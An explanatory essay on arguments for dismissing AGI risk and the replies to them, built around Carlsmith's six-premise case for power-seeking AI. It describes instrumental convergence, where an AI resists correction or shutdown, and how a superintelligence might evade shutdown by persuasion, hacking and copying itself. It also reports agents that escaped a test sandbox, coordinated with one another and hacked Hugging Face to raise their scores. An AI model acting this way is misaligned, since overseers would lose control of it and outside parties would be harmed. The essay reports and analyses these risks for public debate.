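# Why some people dismiss the risk from artificial general intelligence, and how capability trends are used to argue for taking it seriously

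## What is AGI risk, and what does it mean to dismiss it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. AGI risk is the possibility that either kind of AI causes a catastrophe through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Some of the researchers and executives who build AI consider the danger comparable to that of nuclear war. Others think it is remote or manageable, or that discussing it distracts from the harm AI already does. Some decline to treat it as a serious question.

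The best-known statement of the worry is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco organisation, published on 30 May 2023. It called on the world to make preventing human extinction by AI "a global priority", along with other dangers to whole societies, like nuclear war and pandemics. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won computing's Turing Award, and the heads of two leading laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The organisers kept the statement short on purpose. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they wrote that people can find it difficult to voice concern about AI's most severe risks.

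The sentence is short and gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would come about, so a biologist who fears engineered viruses and a computer scientist who fears a runaway superintelligence could both sign it. A critic could agree with either of them about the facts and still refuse to sign it, because the sentence is about priorities.

### Terms that shift in the argument

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes AGI as systems that perform well across a wide range of tasks, much as humans do. Read loosely, this definition includes a chatbot that drafts contracts and debugs code tolerably well. A far stricter definition requires AI to match people across most intellectual work. Two people can therefore agree on everything a product does and still disagree about whether AGI exists.

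The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, instead bases his argument on systems that make and carry out plans, understand what power over people would let them do, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. Such a system need not be good at everything, and it need not be a superintelligence. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) describes a future in which millions of AIs with only human-level ability run large parts of the economy and its weapons, and come into conflict with people. So a sceptic who shows that superintelligence is an incoherent idea, perhaps because intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep going up, has answered one version of the worry but not these two.

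Writers disagree even more about what "existential risk" means. Carlsmith uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes permanent collapse and inescapable dystopia as well as extinction. Swoboda and colleagues prefer to reserve the term for extinction, because that is what most of the public discussion is about. Cappelen and colleagues include extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so deep that people no longer make meaningful choices. They exclude a world where AI systems govern but people keep a good deal of freedom in their private lives.

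Suppose that last world arrives and is permanent. On Carlsmith's argument it probably counts as an existential catastrophe, since humanity has lost power for good, but on the other two usages it does not. Two forecasters who both expected this future could therefore report different levels of "existential risk", one near 100 per cent and the other near zero. "Catastrophic risk" is the weaker term. Cappelen and colleagues use it for cases in which AI systems kill millions of people or more, but Swoboda and colleagues found writers on both sides of the debate, including Bengio, who use the two terms interchangeably.

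*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends, and misaligned if it pursues unintended ones. Developers have control of a system as long as they can reliably predict or steer what it does. A perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but developers might also keep a misaligned one under control with good enough safeguards.

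The same authors reviewed 19 empirical studies and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". They define the term as a description of the strength and direction of the evidence, which has serious gaps in validity. It is not an estimate of probability, though a casual reader will take it to mean "unlikely".

### Two routes, and the argument for loss of control

In the misuse or accident route, people do the damage with AI as their tool. Swoboda and colleagues cite an experiment by Urbina and others, who showed that an AI system designed to invent medicines could generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known agent. This route doesn't require AGI. In the loss-of-control route, the system itself pursues goals that clash with human interests, and writers usually assume AGI or something beyond it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare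 and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped guide, covers malicious use in one chapter and places loss of control under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability.

Neither route has to be sudden. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts an overt AI takeover with an accumulative path, in which damage to security, the economy and political institutions builds up until a trigger causes irreversible collapse. People could also give up control gradually, handing decisions to AI systems under competitive pressure or out of trust until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. Dismissing AGI risk by ridiculing robot uprisings does not address these slower possibilities.

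The loss-of-control argument starts from the difficulty of specifying exactly what we want. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and then could not eat. The argument holds that an AI system with a slightly wrong objective would have reason to protect itself, gather resources and resist correction, whatever the objective was, because a system that is switched off achieves nothing. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence: the same intermediate steps are useful for very different final goals. A capable system with the wrong goals might also try to spread and to evade the people containing it. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread or evade cleanup.

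He sets the argument out in six steps, each of which assumes the ones before it. In plainer words:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, that plan, and that understand how power would serve their plans.
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
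4. Some deployed systems do seek power in ways nobody intended, with very large effects (Carlsmith suggests more than $1 trillion of damage).
5. This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

The probability of the whole is the product of the steps:

$$P = P(1) \times P(2 \mid 1) \times P(3 \mid 1,2) \times \dots \times P(6 \mid 1,\dots,5)$$

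Carlsmith put the probability of a catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5 per cent in April 2021, and raised it to more than 10 per cent a year later. He calls the estimate subjective and highly unstable. Someone can think every premise more likely than not and still get a total of about 5 per cent, since six premises at 60 per cent each multiply to just under that. Because the probabilities are multiplied, a sceptic needs to confidently reject only one premise to arrive at a low total.

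Other versions of the argument rely on different premises. Swoboda and colleagues include an intelligence explosion, the rapid growth in ability that might follow once AI systems can improve themselves. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, treats fast destruction and a gradual build-up of power as alternatives, either of which would be enough for the argument. Carlsmith puts less weight on rapid self-improvement than many earlier writers did. Refuting the intelligence explosion would therefore seriously weaken the version in Swoboda and colleagues, weaken Grace's less, and have little effect on the six premises above.

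### Four ways to set the risk aside

A person who waves away AGI risk may mean any of four quite different things.

One argument for dismissing the risk is that AGI will not come soon, which denies or postpones premise 1. Some who hold this view, notably Gary Marcus, argue that making language models larger will not give them the ability to plan. Carlsmith chose 2070 as his deadline so that his readers would expect to live to see the answer, but he says the main arguments do not need a particular date. Someone who expects AGI in 2100 can therefore accept all six premises without the deadline and dispute only the urgency.

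Another view is that AGI will come and people will be able to control it. People who hold this view accept premises 1 and 2 but reject at least one of premises 3 to 5. Some are optimistic about alignment, like the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote. She does not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Someone who is optimistic about oversight accepts that some systems will have bad goals, but expects people to be able to detect those systems and switch them off.

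Another position is that the risk may be real but other problems matter more. Carl Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, fears people who use AI to oppress and kill others more than he fears AI. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who regards "capture and centralized control of AI" as the biggest danger. LeCun also thinks the risk of an unstoppable takeover is overblown, so he holds two of the four positions, as many people do. But someone could hold this position without the others, because even if all six premises were true, a government might do more good by spending its next million on something else.

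The last position is that the question does not deserve examination because it is too speculative, too silly, or raised by the wrong people. Someone who holds this position takes no stand on any premise. It is easy to attribute it to people who do not hold it. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Steven Pinker (2026) recounts how the blogger Scott Alexander, who has put the chance of human extinction by AI between one in five and one in three, challenged him to a public debate for money. Pinker declined because he considers competitive debates a poor way to seek the truth. His refusal could be mistaken for a view that the question does not deserve examination, but he then published a 52-minute essay on the subject.

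Cappelen and colleagues would ask all four groups how humanity survives. They see four main ways: the science stalls, humanity bans the research, powerful systems turn out to have tolerable goals, or people catch and disable the systems whose goals are not tolerable. Disaster requires all four to fail. They conclude that nobody can rule out a significant risk without unreasonable confidence in some of the four. Their conclusion depends heavily on the probabilities. If each way has a 50 per cent chance of working when the others have failed, the risk is about 6 per cent. If each has an 80 per cent chance, the risk is below 0.2 per cent, which many people would call small. A person can also expect survival without dismissing the risk. Someone who counts on a worldwide ban, for example, presumably thinks the danger is serious enough to bring one about.

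People who dismiss AGI risk for different reasons interpret the same evidence differently. In 2026, according to TVW, frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose systems) broke containment during tests and hacked into real companies. Mother Jones cites one such case, an attack on Hugging Face, as an example of models' tendency to prioritize a good test score over their designers' intentions. For someone who thinks AGI is distant, the attack is evidence of hacking skill and only indirect evidence of general ability. Trust in our ability to control AI is much harder to defend after the attack, because containment failed and the system's aim had drifted from its designers', although someone with that trust can reply that tests are meant to find such failures. Someone who prioritizes present-day harms can correctly call the attack a cybersecurity problem. Someone who thinks the subject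 isn't worth examining has made no forecast for the attack to contradict, but will find it harder to explain why nobody should examine it.

### Reasons and causes

A reason for a belief, good or bad, bears on whether the belief is true, while a psychological cause explains how a person came to hold it. For example, a software engineer might say she thinks AGI risk is negligible because language models still make elementary mistakes, while her friend thinks she believes it because her savings are in AI shares. Both could be right, but only the engineer's answer helps anyone decide how large the risk is.

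Both sides are tempted to explain why their opponents hold a belief instead of showing that it is false. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball treats AI doom as a story that the AI industry has imposed. If he is right, that would explain why so many people have heard of the idea, but it would not make any of the six premises false. Believers do the same when they attribute scepticism to exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how fast an exponentially growing quantity will rise, since sceptics may well have the bias and still be correct.

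The causes of a person's belief do matter when others have to rely on that person's word. In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, reported on research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in the report. Readers could not check the reasons themselves, so it was fair to ask whether METR was independent. By its own account, METR takes no money from the laboratories, but some of its staff have strong social ties to people who work there. METR's independence affects how far to trust it, but is not evidence about what the redacted pages contained.

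### The dispute in November 2026

Alarm among safety researchers rose sharply that autumn. Franzen traces this to 8 September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. By November, Mother Jones was quoting Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, as "scared, sad, and angry" because he now expected an intelligence explosion in 2027 after all. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance of a disaster killing very large numbers of people within six months, or of an overthrow of the government. Mother Jones regards the six-month fear as an outlier and reports that most of this small community thought such extreme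 risks were a few years away and not inevitable.

Critics such as Pinker, whose essay appeared on 23 November, remained unconvinced. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute says people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence, while concrete technical dangers, such as AI in the operation of nuclear systems, need rigorous assessment. Her view is reported in Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, a Romanian summary of an expert panel in WIRED. Both sides could cite new data. METR estimated that AI had roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, while OpenAI found only a small gain on a similar measure of its own.

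More evidence would help, but Mother Jones points out that there is little time to wait for it if the most worried forecasters are right. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

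## What arguments are given for dismissing AGI risk?

The evidence dilemma applies only to people who think the risk might be real, because someone with a good enough reason to think it negligible can wait for more evidence. Most of the reasons sceptics give contradict one of Carlsmith's six premises, but a few are consistent with all six.

### AGI is far off, or out of reach of current methods

Yann LeCun thinks the AI industry is taking the wrong approach by relying on large language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text. In his view, a system trained this way never acquires a working model of the physical world, so it cannot foresee the results of its own actions well enough to plan. He left Meta to found a company that builds world models instead. According to the French magazine Alliancy, he still held in September 2026 that language models would not lead to human-level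 intelligence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that these models copy patterns without reliably grasping what the patterns are about. The Spanish newspaper Expansión reported the same month that he disputed that GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, was AGI.

Premise 1 is that systems able to plan and to beat the best humans at tasks that bring power will become possible and affordable. Both men reject it, but only for current methods. LeCun expects machines to match people eventually by another route. If he is right about everything, the danger depends on an invention that he and others are trying to make.

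Steven Pinker's objection would apply to any method. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), he argues that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as an amount of power, on a scale that runs from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it has to learn about the world through observation and experiment. On this view, even a brilliant machine would have to wait for the results of a drug trial.

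In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replies that he doesn't need a theory of intelligence. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will surpass humans. He concedes that progress will level off somewhere, but says nobody has a compelling reason to think this will happen just short of human ability. He also cites research that finds a general factor of mental ability in rats and primates, much like the one IQ tests measure in people. He sees the same pattern in AI, where the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts.

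The comparison between models is weaker than it looks. Alexander compares different generations, and developers generally gave each generation more computing power and data than the last. Many abilities could therefore improve together without a single faculty behind them, just as large cities have both more hospitals and more theatres than small ones. Still, Alexander's argument doesn't require a single faculty, only that machines become good enough at the tasks in premise 1, and so far he has predicted their progress better than Pinker has. In 2022 Marcus had noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not reliably give the number of trophies on a table after someone adds one to two. Alexander expected larger models to manage it, Pinker guessed that they would not, and GPT-4 did. Pinker now admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*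 (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

Mathematics has since provided harder tests. Alexander credits an internal OpenAI model with solving Navier–Stokes, a famous open problem about how fluids flow. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the best-known conjectures in mathematics. *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (Common Dreams, 2026) described the claim as unverified. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz treats it as established in *AI #196* (2026), and reports that Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If the proof holds, it is hard to maintain that these models only copy patterns. LeCun could accept the proof and keep his view, because proving a theorem doesn't require knowing how objects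 fall and break.

The more general reply to all three men extrapolates from measured trends in capability, and sceptics dispute both the measurements and the extrapolation.

### A machine need not want power

People can also dismiss the risk without believing that AGI is remote. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, has argued that we may already have something like it. In Yascha Mounk's interview *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All* (2026), he nevertheless likens the chance of extinction by AI to the chance that aliens land tomorrow, and calls it a "made-up risk" that people believe in because of films. Novelists wrote about journeys to the moon before anyone made one, so although films may well explain why the idea is so familiar, they don't show that the risk is made up.

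In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker argued that being smart is not the same as wanting something. In his view, we tend to imagine clever machines as conquerors because natural selection, a competition, gave our own species both intelligence and a taste for dominance, but engineers don't have to combine the two. He also found the usual disaster stories incoherent, because they feature a machine brilliant enough to take over the world but stupid enough to misread a simple instruction. His standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and uses human bodies as raw material. He still calls it preposterous, and he opened his November essay with a newer example, the ending of *AI 2027*, in which an AI covers the prairies and icecaps with factories, kills most people with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

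Pinker rejects premise 3, that systems without unintended power-seeking are much harder to build than attractive systems with it, and premise 4, that some of these power-seeking systems will do great damage. The best reply grants him that intelligence brings no wish to dominate. As the journalist Drew Clark explains in *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley* (2026), instrumental convergence "only requires competence aimed at a goal". A system with a goal has a reason to protect itself, even if it understands what people want. An employee can know what the company is for and still work for the bonus, and an AI system might likewise understand its designers' wishes while pursuing whatever its training rewarded.

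Mounk cited the attack on Hugging Face to Kaplan as an example of this. OpenAI's agents had problems to solve inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment without internet access. They broke out to look for solutions and for hints on how to do well in the test, coordinating with one another as they went. The goal of a better score is enough to explain this, without assuming the agents were ambitious. The attack is good evidence that an ordinary goal can lead a system to escape its restrictions, but much weaker evidence that such a system could hold off its operators permanently, as premise 5 requires.

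Hanania (2026), in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, compares most of the alarming incidents to crash-testing cars without seatbelts, airbags or automatic braking and then concluding that cars are inherently unsafe. He is right that testing a system without its protections does not measure how dangerous it is in ordinary use. But the sandbox in this incident was also a protection, and it failed. The incident also took place outside the test environment, at another company.

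*Consciousness Still Matters* (The Hinternet, 2026) makes a more philosophical objection in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence would kill us. Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss the question of whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win as a matter of definition. The essayist thinks the answer affects what we should predict, since a thing without a will may not behave like a thing that has one.

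The chess engine Stockfish is an awkward example for both sides. It defends its king whether or not it wants anything, but it does nothing to stop its owner from closing the laptop, because it plans only chess moves. A system has a reason to resist being switched off only if its plans cover the real world and it can foresee its own shutdown. Carlsmith's premise 1 covers only such systems.

### People will have chances to stop it

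Pinker's advice to anyone worried about a malevolent, tamper-proof computer was "don't build one." Swoboda and colleagues take this as the briefest version of what they call the checkpoints argument. In a longer version, published in the magazine *Noema* in 2023, Blake Richards and three co-authors argued that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy, chips and data centres, and would therefore want to preserve us, much as we want to preserve the plants that make our oxygen. The biophysicist Gregory Stock similarly argues in a 2026 book extract, *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, that a future AI would have no need to get rid of people because we would be so useful to it. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice an AI exterminating them and turn the computers off. He has since come to regard AI as an existential risk,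 though mainly because of malicious users.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning like this:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after several distinct checkpoints.
2. These include the decision to build it, the surrender of the resources it runs on, the creation of a fully automated economy, its access to weapons of mass destruction, and the chance to shut it down.
3. At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.

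The conclusion is that people can prevent the catastrophe by making good decisions. Accepting this means rejecting Carlsmith's premise 5, that power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.

The authors think checkpoints after the creation of a superintelligence would be almost worthless, because such a system could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, hack into weapons facilities, and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. They are more hopeful that people could decide not to build it, but people would first have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous and then agree to stop. Recognising the danger may be hard, since new abilities have appeared in AI models without warning, and tools for inspecting a model's inner workings can give plausible but misleading explanations. When the Future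 of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no frontier laboratory joined.

They dismiss the late checkpoints in large part because they define a superintelligence as better than people at nearly everything, and infer that it would beat us at persuasion, hacking and concealment. Pinker would say that this assumes the omniscience he disputes. An off switch might work quite well against AI systems of merely human ability, at least while they ran in a few known data centres.

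The record on the early checkpoint has improved a little since 2023. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197* (2026), reports that OpenAI has agreed to some form of embedded evaluators, outsiders who inspect its work from inside the company. He also reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has set out five things that AI legislation should include. But he lists a new OpenAI model as the latest at the frontier, so the laboratories have not stopped building new models.

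### AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) give the most developed case for thinking that people will stay in control, in *AI as Normal Technology*. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool, think it will probably remain one, and believe we should treat it as one. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they are not predicting a small effect. They consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

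Narayanan and Kapoor replace the single idea of intelligence, which they call slippery (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025), with capability and power. Capability is roughly what a system can do, and power is how much it is in a position to change. A program that could run a hospital better than its managers do would have no power over patients until somebody gave it passwords, a budget and the authority to use them. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, the blogger dkalish explains that people who fear superintelligence expect more capable models to become more powerful more or less automatically, so they concentrate on keeping control of the models. Narayanan and Kapoor do not accept that assumption, and look for safety in institutions, incentives and regulation.

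Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, companies turn it into products, people and firms decide whether to adopt them, and use gradually spreads through the economy. Each stage has its own speed limit. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, which gives individuals, firms and governments many points at which to intervene. They think this would remain true even if AI systems began to improve themselves, because many of the limits on a system's power lie outside the system, such as the hospital program's need for the hospital's permission.

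Someone who accepts all this rejects premise 5 and expects the deployment in premise 2 to be slow. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from unforeseen shocks. They warn that drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be normal, since the main dangers would then be familiar ones such as inequality.

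Their critics mostly attack the claim about speed. dkalish expects the profit motive and the race between the United States and China to push AI past the obstacles. *AI is not normal technology*, a LessWrong post, agrees that benchmarks can mislead and that adoption is slow where mistakes can be fatal, but argues that the two authors still understate what AI could do to human life. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions the comparison with the Industrial Revolution. When machines replaced physical labor, people moved to mental work, and it is not obvious where they would move once machines replaced that too.

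The attack on Hugging Face is a more direct problem for the claim that risks arise at deployment. The agents were still being tested and hadn't been deployed, so the slow spread of products through the economy did not protect the company they broke into. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that better containment during testing is another way to intervene. But that intervention would have to happen inside the laboratory and keep up with the speed of development, which they say we needn't worry about so much.

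They also say that they are stating a worldview, have put no probabilities on it, and are describing the median outcome. A person can agree with them about the median and still worry, because an existential catastrophe would be far out in the tail of the distribution. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo published a forecast of AI up to 2026 that they call eerily accurate about the technology and mostly wrong about its social effects. They conclude that institutions will have to react nimbly to surprises, which makes AI a more serious challenge.

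### The real weakness is human

Some critics think the problem is human failings, whatever the machine can do. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey attributes many of the risks to "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". Swoboda and colleagues develop this idea into what they call the argument from human frailty. According to this argument, AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human failings, such as carelessness, ignorance, malice and weak regulation. We can therefore reduce the risk by reducing those failings, which we have good reasons to do anyway, so there is little need to spend significant resources on scenarios of AGI takeover. This is an argument about spending, and someone could accept it along with all six of Carlsmith's premises.

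According to the paper, this argument goes wrong at the last step. Someone has to study the extreme scenarios to know which failings matter most, and a society can do that while improving its regulators. The paper also gives a reason to doubt that harm always requires human failings. Several groups of researchers could each do something harmless and still produce results that are dangerous in combination. A defender could call the lack of coordination a failing too, but if every technological harm counts as human failure by definition, we learn nothing about AI from the premise. Some failings may also be impossible to fix. Hinton and LeCun disagree so much that at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong, and we might get only one attempt with a superintelligence.

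The part of this argument that holds up is useful mainly against misuse and accidents, where better training, tighter access and stricter rules can prevent a great deal of harm. It is less useful against misalignment, because that is an unsolved engineering problem, and taking more care would not by itself solve it, even if the problem can be called a human failing.

### The talk of doom distracts from present harm

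In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* asked people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI was already causing harm. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch likewise wanted people to focus on misinformation, biased systems and the erosion of privacy. The philosopher David Thorstad argued that technology companies use talk of doomsday to look responsible and deflect attention from the damage they are doing.

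Some critics argue that talk of existential risk distracts from real harm. Swoboda and colleagues identify four ways it is supposed to do this: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation, allows companies to turn the discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that do not exist yet.

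The paper finds little support for any of the four. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but the paper argues that ChatGPT's success explains both the investment and the worry. Executives dominated policy debates in other industries long before anyone feared AI. Companies respond to present embarrassments that threaten their brands, as Google did when it took an image generator offline for producing historically inaccurate pictures. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what the argument would lead us to expect.

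Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, and then answered questions about how much various AI risks concerned them. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. Overall, people worried much more about the immediate harms.

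This is good evidence that worry about extinction doesn't crowd out other worries, but the experiments measured only how members of the public felt soon after reading some headlines. The distraction argument is strongest when it concerns parliamentary time, newspaper space and research grants, which are scarcer than worry, and there the evidence is thinner. Swoboda and colleagues rely on a few cases and on a 2023 blog post by Erich Grunewald, who found that interest in AI ethics and funding for it had held steady or grown. They accept that there may be some trade-offs, because cleaning biased training data, for example, may do nothing to reduce the extreme risks. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which is a reason to check the cases but does not make them wrong. Even if the distraction were proven, it would not change the size of the risk.

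*The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion, argues that caution could also deprive us of AI's benefits. It suggests replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" in claims about AI, which it says makes them much more plausible. AI might design a deadly virus, but the same systems might also design a universal vaccine, and a ban would prevent both. This is a fair objection to a ban meant to prevent misuse. But a vaccine wouldn't help against a system that had escaped human control, and a technology can be both very useful and very dangerous.

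### The warnings serve the companies that issue them

Ball asks why journalists took Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger at their word. Both worked in the industry, and people assumed that whoever makes a technology must understand it best. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a risk above 10 per cent was "not unreasonable", the presenter was too stunned to question him. Ball thinks the industry has spent years encouraging this deference by promoting a myth of super-smart men whose inventions no one else can understand. In this myth, the danger of the product is further proof of their genius. Swoboda and colleagues report a blunter accusation from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on the harms of present-day AI. She regards the extinction story as a diversion by people who have invested heavily in AI companies, and distrusts those who praise the technology one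 day and warn of its dangers the next.

There is some evidence of self-interest in AI leaders' warnings about superintelligence, because warning about a rival's AI also promotes their own. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* describes AI leaders who seem certain that a rival's superintelligence would destroy humanity and that their own would save it. In 2016 Elon Musk accused Google DeepMind of having a philosophy that could produce an AI dictatorship, and he now says people can trust his company, xAI, to build a superintelligence.

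Other facts fit poorly with the accusation that warnings about AI are mainly a way of raising money. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. Sam Altman called superintelligence the greatest threat to humanity's existence in 2015, and his tone has become more optimistic as OpenAI has grown into a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. If the accusation were right, he should have become more alarmed. Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely. In November 2026 Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that humanity might lose control of superintelligence, and Common Dreams reports that critics immediately used his words to demand curbs on companies like his. Defenders of the accusation can answer that large companies often welcome rules that their smaller competitors cannot afford. That is possible,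 but if every warning and every silence counts as self-interest, nothing the companies do could count as evidence against the theory.

Even if the motive is as bad as Gebru thinks, the same suspicion applies to people who offer reassurance. Peter Thiel, who has invested in several AI companies, warned early on that fear would lead to harmful regulation of AI. LeCun dismissed the danger while he worked for Meta. If we ignored everyone with a stake in the answer, we would exclude prominent people on both sides and have to judge the six premises on their merits.

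Ball writes that his real counter-argument concerns the framing, not the probabilities. He also concedes that the industry's leaders now seem to believe their own myth, which makes the fault self-deception more than fraud. His criticism is strongest where the public has only an insider's word to go on. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent, for example, is one man's judgement, and his job doesn't guarantee that he is good at making such judgements.

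### Nobody can put a number on it

Narayanan and Kapoor would extend that complaint to everyone's figures. In their 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways to estimate a probability. The first is to use past cases, as insurers do for house fires, but AI has never caused an extinction. The second is to calculate from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI catastrophe. The third is personal judgement, and we cannot check a forecaster's skill at predicting an event that happens at most once. Pinker calls such estimates "moods with decimal points", as quoted by Robbins (2026) in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*.

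Published estimates of the risk vary widely, which gives people who dismiss it plenty of support. New Humanist cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert put the risk at 5 per cent, while Amodei's estimate is between 10 and 25 per cent and LeCun's is below the odds of an asteroid strike. The estimates also cover different outcomes, since the survey asked about extinction or permanent loss of power, while Amodei is talking about something going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization".

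This objection is to multiplying the probabilities of the six premises, not to the premises themselves. But the risk could still be high even if the estimates are unreliable. LeCun's tiny figure depends on personal judgement as much as Amodei's large one, and a government that ignores the risk because nobody can measure it is acting as if the risk were close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that governments should prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, and they recommend resilience as one such policy.

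Such measures can go as far as a pause in AI development. In Liron Shapira's interview *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE* (2026), Stephen Casper, a computer scientist about to join Harvard as a professor of public policy, says that he supports a pause. He is relatively unworried about extinction by a rogue superintelligence and worries more about a handful of companies holding enormous power over an enfeebled public, so his position doesn't depend on a probability of extinction. Someone whose only reason for a pause is the fear of extinction would need at least a rough probability, because a long pause would also delay the vaccines.

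## Does the absence of visible catastrophe show that the risk is small?

Many people roughly estimate the risk from AI by what has happened so far. They reason that if AI were as dangerous as the warnings suggest, we would have seen serious harm by now. By early 2026, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues, and no catastrophe had followed.

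How much the absence of catastrophe should reassure us depends on what we would have expected to see by now if the danger were real. We judge most dangers by past experience, and this usually works. We can trust a bridge that lorries have crossed every day for fifty years without having a theory of metal fatigue. But that record is a poor guide to what will happen when a lorry ten times as heavy drives onto the bridge, and people who worry about AGI are mostly worried about systems that don't exist yet.

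### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

Someone who searches a drawer for her keys and doesn't find them has excellent evidence that they aren't in the drawer, and almost none that they aren't in the house. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, turns this into arithmetic. Let R be the claim that the risk is real, and E whatever we have observed. Then

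$$P(R \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid R)\,P(R)}{P(E \mid R)\,P(R) + P(E \mid \text{not } R)\,P(\text{not } R)}$$

An observation supports a claim when we would be more likely to see it if the claim were true than if it were false. The larger the ratio of the first likelihood to the second, the more the observation should increase our confidence in the claim.

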